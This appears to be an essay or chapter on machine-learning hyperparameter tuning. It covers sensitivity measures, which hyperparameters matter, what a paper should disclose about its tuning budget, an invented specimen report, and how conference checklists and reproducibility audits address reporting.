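Raw rewards differ enormously between environments, so the scores in each environment are first rescaled to put the 5th percentile at 0 and the 95th at 1. Here is an invented example with three configurations.

| Configuration | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
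| Third | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

Tuning separately gives an average of 0.95 (1.0 and 0.9). The best shared configuration gives 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

Adkins and colleagues plot each algorithm's sensitivity on the horizontal axis and its separately tuned score on the vertical axis. They draw a diagonal line with a slope of 1 through a reference algorithm. An algorithm's tuned score minus its sensitivity equals its score with one shared configuration, so every point on the diagonal has the same shared-configuration score as the reference.

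| Position relative to the reference | Separately tuned score | Score with one shared configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Higher and above the diagonal | Better | Better |
| Higher but below the diagonal | Better | Worse |
| Lower but above the diagonal | Worse | Better |
| Lower and below the diagonal | Worse | Worse |

The study used the plot to examine PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, and six ways of rescaling the numbers it learns from, which some people had recommended as a way to make tuning easier. It tested PPO alone and with each change, using 625 configurations for each of these seven versions. Each configuration was run 200 times in each of five simulated robot environments, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

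None of the changes both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. Three of them rescale the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the usual one, and all three raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. For two of these, sensitivity rose more than the score did, so they made PPO worse for anyone who uses a single configuration. A paper that reported only tuned scores would have shown all three as improvements.

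The algorithms' positions stayed mostly the same when Adkins and colleagues left out any one environment. But all five environments involve similar robots, and the sensitivity measure depends on which environments the researcher includes. Adding easy environments where every configuration works would lower any algorithm's measured sensitivity. Adkins and colleagues also excluded configurations that diverged in more than 10% of runs and averaged the rest over only the runs that didn't diverge, which hides some failures.

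The measured sensitivity is also probably too low for a new environment, because the shared configuration was chosen for its results in the same environments used to measure sensitivity. Omi and colleagues tested shared configurations in environments not used to choose them. For each of six algorithms, they took the median value of every numerical hyperparameter among the top tenth of trials in other environments. Across 25 new environments, this raised the typical score from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70, on a scale where 1 matches the policy that generated the data. Tuning for each environment gave 0.93, so the shared configurations achieved half of tuning's improvement over the library's defaults.

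### Which hyperparameters matter

Two algorithms can be equally sensitive even if one has a single hyperparameter that is difficult to tune and the other has a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore also count how many hyperparameters someone must tune separately for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. The two PPO variants below the diagonal had similar sensitivities, but one did better when only a few hyperparameters were tuned.

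Omi and colleagues measured each hyperparameter's importance by its rank correlation with the score, ignoring the sign, and divided this by the total across all hyperparameters to get its share. For most algorithms, one to three hyperparameters accounted for most of the total. The table shows the median share of the top three hyperparameters for four algorithms on continuous-control tasks.

| Algorithm | Hyperparameters searched | Share of the top three | Share if all mattered equally |
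|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 6 | 88.7% | 50% |
| ReBRAC | 9 | 85.8% | 33.3% |
| VQ-BeT | 12 | 74.5% | 25% |
| BCQ | 11 | 70.9% | 27.3% |

Their summary gives a range of 54% to 78% for the top three, which doesn't match the first two rows, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The general pattern is clear in both sets of figures.

The most important hyperparameter was not always the same. On Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. On continuous-control tasks, the most important hyperparameter was the discount factor (how much future rewards count) for BCQ and the number of hidden units for Decision Transformer. For ACT, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the number of actions planned at a time mattered more on several datasets. Tuning only the learning rate could therefore cover the most important setting for one method but miss it for another.

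Rank correlation may exaggerate this variety because it can miss an effect that rises and then falls. If five increasing learning rates score 60, 80, 90, 80 and 60, the correlation is zero, although the learning rate changes the score by 30 points. An important hyperparameter can therefore look irrelevant when its range is centred on the peak, but have a high correlation when the range covers only one side. Omi and colleagues found the same leading hyperparameters after removing runs near the edges of the ranges, but that doesn't rule out a peak in the middle. Some of their trials also came from an adaptive sampler, which tests some values more than others.

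### What one number leaves out

Here are three invented methods with five configurations each. In all three, the average score is 10 points below the best, so a measure based on that difference gives them the same sensitivity.

| Method | Scores | Best | Average | Expected best of 2 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90, 80, 78, 76, 76 | 90 | 80 | 83.2 |
| Second | 90, 90, 90, 90, 40 | 90 | 80 | 90.0 |
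| Third | 60, 50, 50, 50, 40 | 60 | 50 | 54.0 |

The first method has a narrow peak, so someone with two trials will usually miss its best score. The second is very easy to tune, apart from one bad configuration that anyone would notice and avoid. The third is poor everywhere. A method that always gives the same useless answer would have a sensitivity of zero. Teja S and colleagues made a similar objection to tunability, the gap between a reference configuration and the best one, because it ignores how good the scores are.

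Measures based on a shared configuration have the same limitation, but they can be useful for narrower questions. *PMO-Dock* (2026), a benchmark for designing molecules, measures how much performance a method loses when it reuses settings from related tasks. For one method, GenMol, the loss was relatively large, and settings that did well on one task often did worse on another, so its users should retune it for each category of task. Someone choosing between GenMol and another method would still need to know how well each scores with the number of trials they can run.

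## Writing up the tuning budget

Readers can judge a comparison only by what its paper discloses about the search. The appendix to the 2018 comparison of learning rules listed both the search ranges and the winning values, so readers could see that some of those values lay outside the ranges. Most papers could fit this information, and much more, into one table.

### What to disclose

| Item | What readers may wrongly assume without it |
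|---|---|
| Every hyperparameter, searched or fixed, with the fixed values | "Adam" means Adam with epsilon tuned, when only the learning rate varied |
| Ranges and sampling distributions | The search covered low learning rates, when uniform draws hardly ever reached them |
| Trials started, finished, failed and abandoned | A method is easy to tune, when the paper left out the trials that failed |
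| Stopping rule | A configuration was weak, when it only started slowly |
| Selection measure and data split | The score comes from fresh data, when it is the best of 60 scores on the test set |
| Seeds, and what the error bars cover | A repeat of the search would give nearly the same result |
| Total compute for each method | Equal trials took equal time |
| Chosen values and their distance from the range edges | The search found the best value, when a better one may lie just outside |
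| Exploratory runs that shaped the ranges | A newcomer could get the same result with the final number of trials |

The description of the search space can be short. Lourie and colleagues described theirs for one language model in a sentence. They used a logarithmic scale for the learning rate (0.000001 to 0.001) and linear scales for the number of epochs (1 to 4), batch size (16 to 64), dropout (0 to 0.3) and length of warmup (0 to 0.6 of the first epoch).

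A paper that reports a trial count should say whether it includes failed trials. Choi and colleagues counted only trials whose training loss stayed finite, and continued each search until they had a fixed number of them. If 10% of method A's trials fail and 60% of method B's do, getting 50 successful trials takes about 56 attempts for A and 125 for B. Reporting "50 trials each" would hide that difference.

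These counts are hard to recover later. Zhang and Zhao had not logged how many models their search tried on each dataset, so they assumed about 40. When they logged the number in their corrected rerun, the median was 16 and the maximum was 564. Their project had also once been publicized as beating a prediction market on 70% of about 2,000 forecasts, but the records behind that claim no longer existed, so they told readers to treat it as unsupported.

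For the distance from the edges, it helps to give each chosen value's position in its range. On a logarithmic scale,

```
position = log(chosen / lowest) / log(highest / lowest)
```

A value at 50% is in the middle, and one at 4% is close to the bottom.

### The effort behind the ranges

Exploratory runs are the hardest item to report. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Choi and colleagues ran 24 trials per optimizer over wide ranges, used the results to narrow them, and then ran 16 more. The search space for Adam shrank as follows.

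```
epsilon        from 20 factors of ten to 4
α / epsilon    from 6 factors of ten to 2
share kept     4/20 × 2/6 = 1/15
```

Of 16 random trials in the original space, about one would have fallen in the final space. A paper that reported only the last 16 trials would therefore have made Adam with a tuned epsilon look much easier to tune than it was. Choi and colleagues published both sets of ranges for this reason.

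They also wrote that the effort of choosing a search space "cannot easily be quantified", because their first guesses drew on experience with the same models and optimizers. This is a bigger problem with a new learning rule, which only its inventor may have tuned.

A researcher can still count everything that leaves a log. A simple policy is to include every run of either method on the task, or on a smaller version of it, since the project began. Runs with bugs count too if anyone used their results to choose a setting. The paper also needs a sentence on where the first search ranges came from and who had used each method before, since the logs don't record this.

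### A specimen report

Suppose a paper introduces a learning rule, R, and compares it with backpropagation. Both train the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with Adam. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Backpropagation | Rule R |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.00003 to 0.003 |
| 1 − β₁ | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.5 |
| Noise level | Not used | 0.01 to 1 |
| Sampling | Random, logarithmic scale | Same |
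| Fixed settings | β₂ = 0.999, ε = 10⁻⁸, batch size 128, no weight decay | Same |
| Exploratory trials, 20 epochs each | 20 | 45 |
| Source of the first ranges | Published advice for Adam | Six months of work on R with MNIST |
| Trials started | 60 | 60 |
| Failed (infinite loss, after 5 epochs on average) | 4 | 12 |
| Abandoned at epoch 20 | 28 | 24 |
| Finished all 100 epochs | 28 | 24 |
| Stopping rule | At epoch 20, stop the half with lower validation accuracy | Same, applied separately |
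| Check of the stopping rule | Finished 5 random abandoned trials; none beat the winner | Same result |
| Selection | Highest accuracy at epoch 100 on 5,000 validation images | Same |
| Chosen learning rate (position) | 0.0012 (54%) | 0.0004 (56%) |
| Chosen 1 − β₁ (position) | 0.08 (43%) | 0.15 (63%) |
| Chosen noise level (position) | Not used | 0.012 (4%) |
| Seeds | 1 per trial, 5 new ones for the winner | Same |
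| Epochs trained, all runs | 4,680 | 4,740 |
| GPU-hours, all runs | 39 | 59 |
| Winning trial, validation accuracy | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Five new runs, test accuracy (standard deviation) | 83.2% (0.2) | 84.1% (0.2) |
| Variation between repeated searches | Not measured | Not measured |

A reader can check that the trials and epochs add up. For backpropagation, 4 failed, 28 abandoned and 28 finished trials make 60. The exploratory trials took 400 epochs, the search 3,380, the check of the stopping rule 400 and the five new runs 500, for a total of 4,680.

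The main text could summarise the comparison like this:

> After one search of 60 random trials per rule, R averaged 84.1% test accuracy over five new runs and backpropagation averaged 83.2%. We ran more exploratory trials for R than for backpropagation (45 against 20) and did not repeat the searches, so more tuning of backpropagation might close the gap.

Here is a bad summary of the same experiment, with letters marking its faults:

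> Rule R significantly outperforms (a) backpropagation on image classification (b), with 85.0% accuracy against 83.2% (c). Both rules were fully tuned (d) with the same budget (e).

| | Fault |
|---|---|
| a | The lead is large compared with the variation between seeds, but that supports a claim about two configurations, not two learning rules. |
| b | The experiment used one dataset and one network. |
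| c | R's figure is its winning trial's validation accuracy, while backpropagation's is the average test accuracy of new runs. This doubles the lead from 0.9 points to 1.8. |
| d | Nobody checked whether more trials would help, and R's noise level was near the bottom of its range. |
| e | The final searches had equal numbers of trials, but R had more than twice as many exploratory trials and used half as much compute again. |

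R's position at the edge of its noise range is a minor problem for the claim. A wider range could only have improved R's best score, so the limited range can't explain R's lead. If R had lost, the same 4% would have been a serious weakness.

### Publishing every run

Releasing data from each run lets readers do analyses that a summary table doesn't allow. Xin released the code, the configurations and a summary of each of the 81 completed runs in the comparison of weight-decay schedules for Muon, along with the script that draws every figure, so readers who doubt the fitted curves can fit others.

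Xin's paper is also a good example of how to report awkward facts. It lists the stages of the study, beginning with 6 runs at the shared setting and 39 in the first grid. The main results table marks each estimated optimum that fell outside the sampled range. Xin also reported a larger model that was planned but never trained, and a result under a different learning-rate schedule that contradicted all three predictions made in advance. The paper does not give the number of failed runs.

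Zhang and Zhao released their results for each dataset, along with scripts that generate every number in the paper from those results. This prevents copying mistakes, but it can't recover information that nobody logged, such as the number of models tried in their original runs.

Akhtar and colleagues described some aspects of their 23 candidates per optimizer well. They gave the number added at each of three stages, reported that none had failed, and stated the selection rule, including how it broke ties. They noted that the learning rates selected for AdamW and Muon were inside the search range on every workload. A third optimizer's selected learning rate and weight decay were both at the edge of their ranges, so they advised caution about its results. But the paper doesn't list the candidates' values, so readers can't tell whether AdamW's selected weight decay of 0.45 on both image workloads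 was the highest value tried.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The same lead supports different wording depending on how the researcher tuned each method.

| Evidence | Justified wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One shared default setting | "With Adam's default settings, R scored higher than backpropagation." | "R is more accurate than backpropagation." |
| Equal small budgets, with repeated searches | "In five searches of 10 trials each, R's winners averaged 2 points more." | "R can reach a higher accuracy." |
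| Tuning curves with confidence bands, 125 trials each | "R had the higher median best score for budgets of 5 to 20 trials, where the 80% bands did not overlap." | "R is better at any budget." |
| Near-exhaustive tuning | "Going from 300 to 600 trials improved neither rule by more than 0.1 points, and R's best configuration scored higher on new seeds." | "R is easier to tune." |

A default setting can support a practical claim if people use it. Many people use Adam's defaults, so the first row is useful to them, but it doesn't show how well R could perform.

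The upper limit of 20 trials in the third row comes from Lourie and colleagues' rule of thumb, since 125 / 6.25 = 20. If trials of the two methods take different amounts of compute, the horizontal axis should show compute. Lourie and colleagues did this when they tested whether to tune the number of epochs. They measured compute as the number of trials times the average number of epochs per trial, and found weak evidence that keeping the default number of epochs was better.

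Even near-exhaustive tuning supports a claim only about the search spaces used. Choi and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who fixes epsilon at 10⁻⁸. The same principle applies to any setting left out of the search.

### When there was only one run

With a very large model, a researcher may be able to train each method only once. The write-up should then explain where the settings came from and what the single run can't show. For example:

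> We trained one 7-billion-parameter model with each optimizer. We predicted each optimizer's learning rate from searches at three smaller sizes, with 60 trials per optimizer at each size, and tried no other learning rates at full size. The new optimizer's final loss was 0.01 lower, but we can't tell how much of this difference is due to the random seed or to one learning rate being better predicted than the other.

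The researcher can use an estimate of seed variation from a smaller model, as Xin did for the two larger sizes, as long as the paper discloses this. The write-up should also list any changes the researcher made during the run. If the new method's loss jumped and someone restarted it from a saved copy with a lower learning rate, that method received some tuning that an untouched baseline did not.

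A budget that allowed only one run per algorithm explains why the evidence is weak, but it doesn't justify a stronger claim. The researcher can report which of the two runs had the lower loss and base the general claim on results from the smaller models.

### What conferences and researchers ask for

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires a checklist with every submission, in which authors answer each question yes, no or not applicable. In the 2026 template, a justified "no" is generally acceptable, but the organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing.

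NeurIPS asks three questions that concern tuning: whether the paper specifies the hyperparameters and "how they were chosen", whether it has suitable error bars, and whether it gives enough information about compute. Under the guidelines, authors should explain what kind of variation the error bars capture. They should also report the compute for each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance on preliminary or failed ones.

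The table compares this with the advice in three papers.

| | NeurIPS | Zhang and Zhao | Choi and colleagues | Lourie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search ranges | Not by name | No | Yes | Warn that results depend on them |
| Number of trials | No | Yes | No | Yes, through the tuning curve |
| Compute | Per run and in total | Actual time used by each system | No | Cost per trial |
| Unreported runs | Whether they used extra compute | No | Published their own first ranges | No |
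| Uncertainty | Error bars and what they cover | Compare the lead with the noise | No | Confidence bands |

A paper could meet the NeurIPS reporting requirements and still omit the search ranges, the number of trials and each method's share of the compute. "We chose hyperparameters by random search on validation data" arguably answers the question about how the authors chose them. NeurIPS asks only whether there was extra compute, not how much of it each method used.

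Zhang and Zhao drew their list from their own mistakes and put the checks that take the least work first. Besides the items in the table, they recommend tracing every place where the code reads the test data and enforcing time limits from outside the search. They also warn against counting tiny differences as wins. In their original comparison, they called a tie only when scores differed by less than a millionth, although the standard error was closer to a hundredth.

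Some language-processing conferences have been more specific. In 2021, NAACL used a *Reproducibility Checklist* to ask for the exact number of training and evaluation runs in a hyperparameter search. The author guidance from ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for several such conferences, cites the paper by Dodge and colleagues that introduced tuning curves.

### Whether checklists change practice

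There is little direct evidence on whether prompting authors helps. At NeurIPS in 2024, authors could try a language-model assistant that compared their checklist answers with their paper. Of 78 authors who answered a survey, 35 named specific changes they would make, such as adding details about experiments or compute. That suggests prompting helps some authors, but the survey recorded only intended changes, and authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond.

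Keita and Homan (2026) take a harsher view in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, arguing that a checklist verifies what authors intended but not what they ran, because authors who invented their results can answer "yes" to every question. They cite a survey of 400 papers from two AI conferences in which the average paper documented only 20% to 30% of what was needed to reproduce it, and none documented everything. The survey came out before NeurIPS introduced its current checklist in 2021, so it shows that reporting was poor but not that checklists fail.

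Their other evidence concerns review committees that test the code submitted with papers. A study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences found that 40% came with code or other materials, and that 44% of those ran successfully. Introducing the committees made no statistically significant difference to either figure. This is a better test because it covers a change in policy, but it measured whether code ran, not whether papers reported their tuning budgets honestly. The audit of LoRA papers described earlier found that most presented results at a fixed learning rate, so common practice still falls short.

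A completed checklist may also be uninformative. In a typical case, *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) answers "yes" to the compute question and justifies this with one sentence pointing to a table. That answer is acceptable, but a reader has to open the table to learn whether it includes preliminary runs.

Some researchers are therefore trying to verify what authors report. In the conference audit described in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), authors list each experimental figure and table and declare whether the submitted code can reproduce it. An AI agent then checks the code and drafts requests for fixes, which go to the authors once approved. This can catch a result that the code doesn't produce, but rerunning the winning configuration can't show how many other configurations the authors tried.

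Keita and Homan's software, K-Veritas, addresses that gap by registering every run it observes, including failed and interrupted ones, with an outside service. The signed record then shows how many runs took place and how many the authors kept. Authors can still hide runs by doing them without the software. A poorly tuned baseline would also pass, because the software doesn't check whether the search was adequate.

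### Checks for a reader who has only the paper

1. **Find out what the main score is.** An average over new seeds on test data is a fair estimate. A best-run result is not, especially if the rival's score is an average.
2. **Look for the baseline's own search.** If the authors copied its settings or used the new method's, the result applies only to those settings.
3. **Compare the chosen values with the ranges.** A baseline value at the edge, or outside the stated range, weakens a claim that the new method is better.
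4. **Compare the effort.** Count the searched hyperparameters, trials and compute for each method, including exploratory runs. Check that the finished, failed and abandoned trials add up to the number started.
5. **Compare the lead with the possible selection bias.** If the authors chose configurations on the test set, multiply the standard error by √(2 ln K) for K trials. With 60 trials, 10,000 test images and 84% accuracy, this gives about 1.05 points, so a lead of 0.9 would not be convincing.
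6. **Reword the claim to fit the evidence.** If the paper gives no tuning budget for the baseline, the most it supports is that one configuration scored higher than another.
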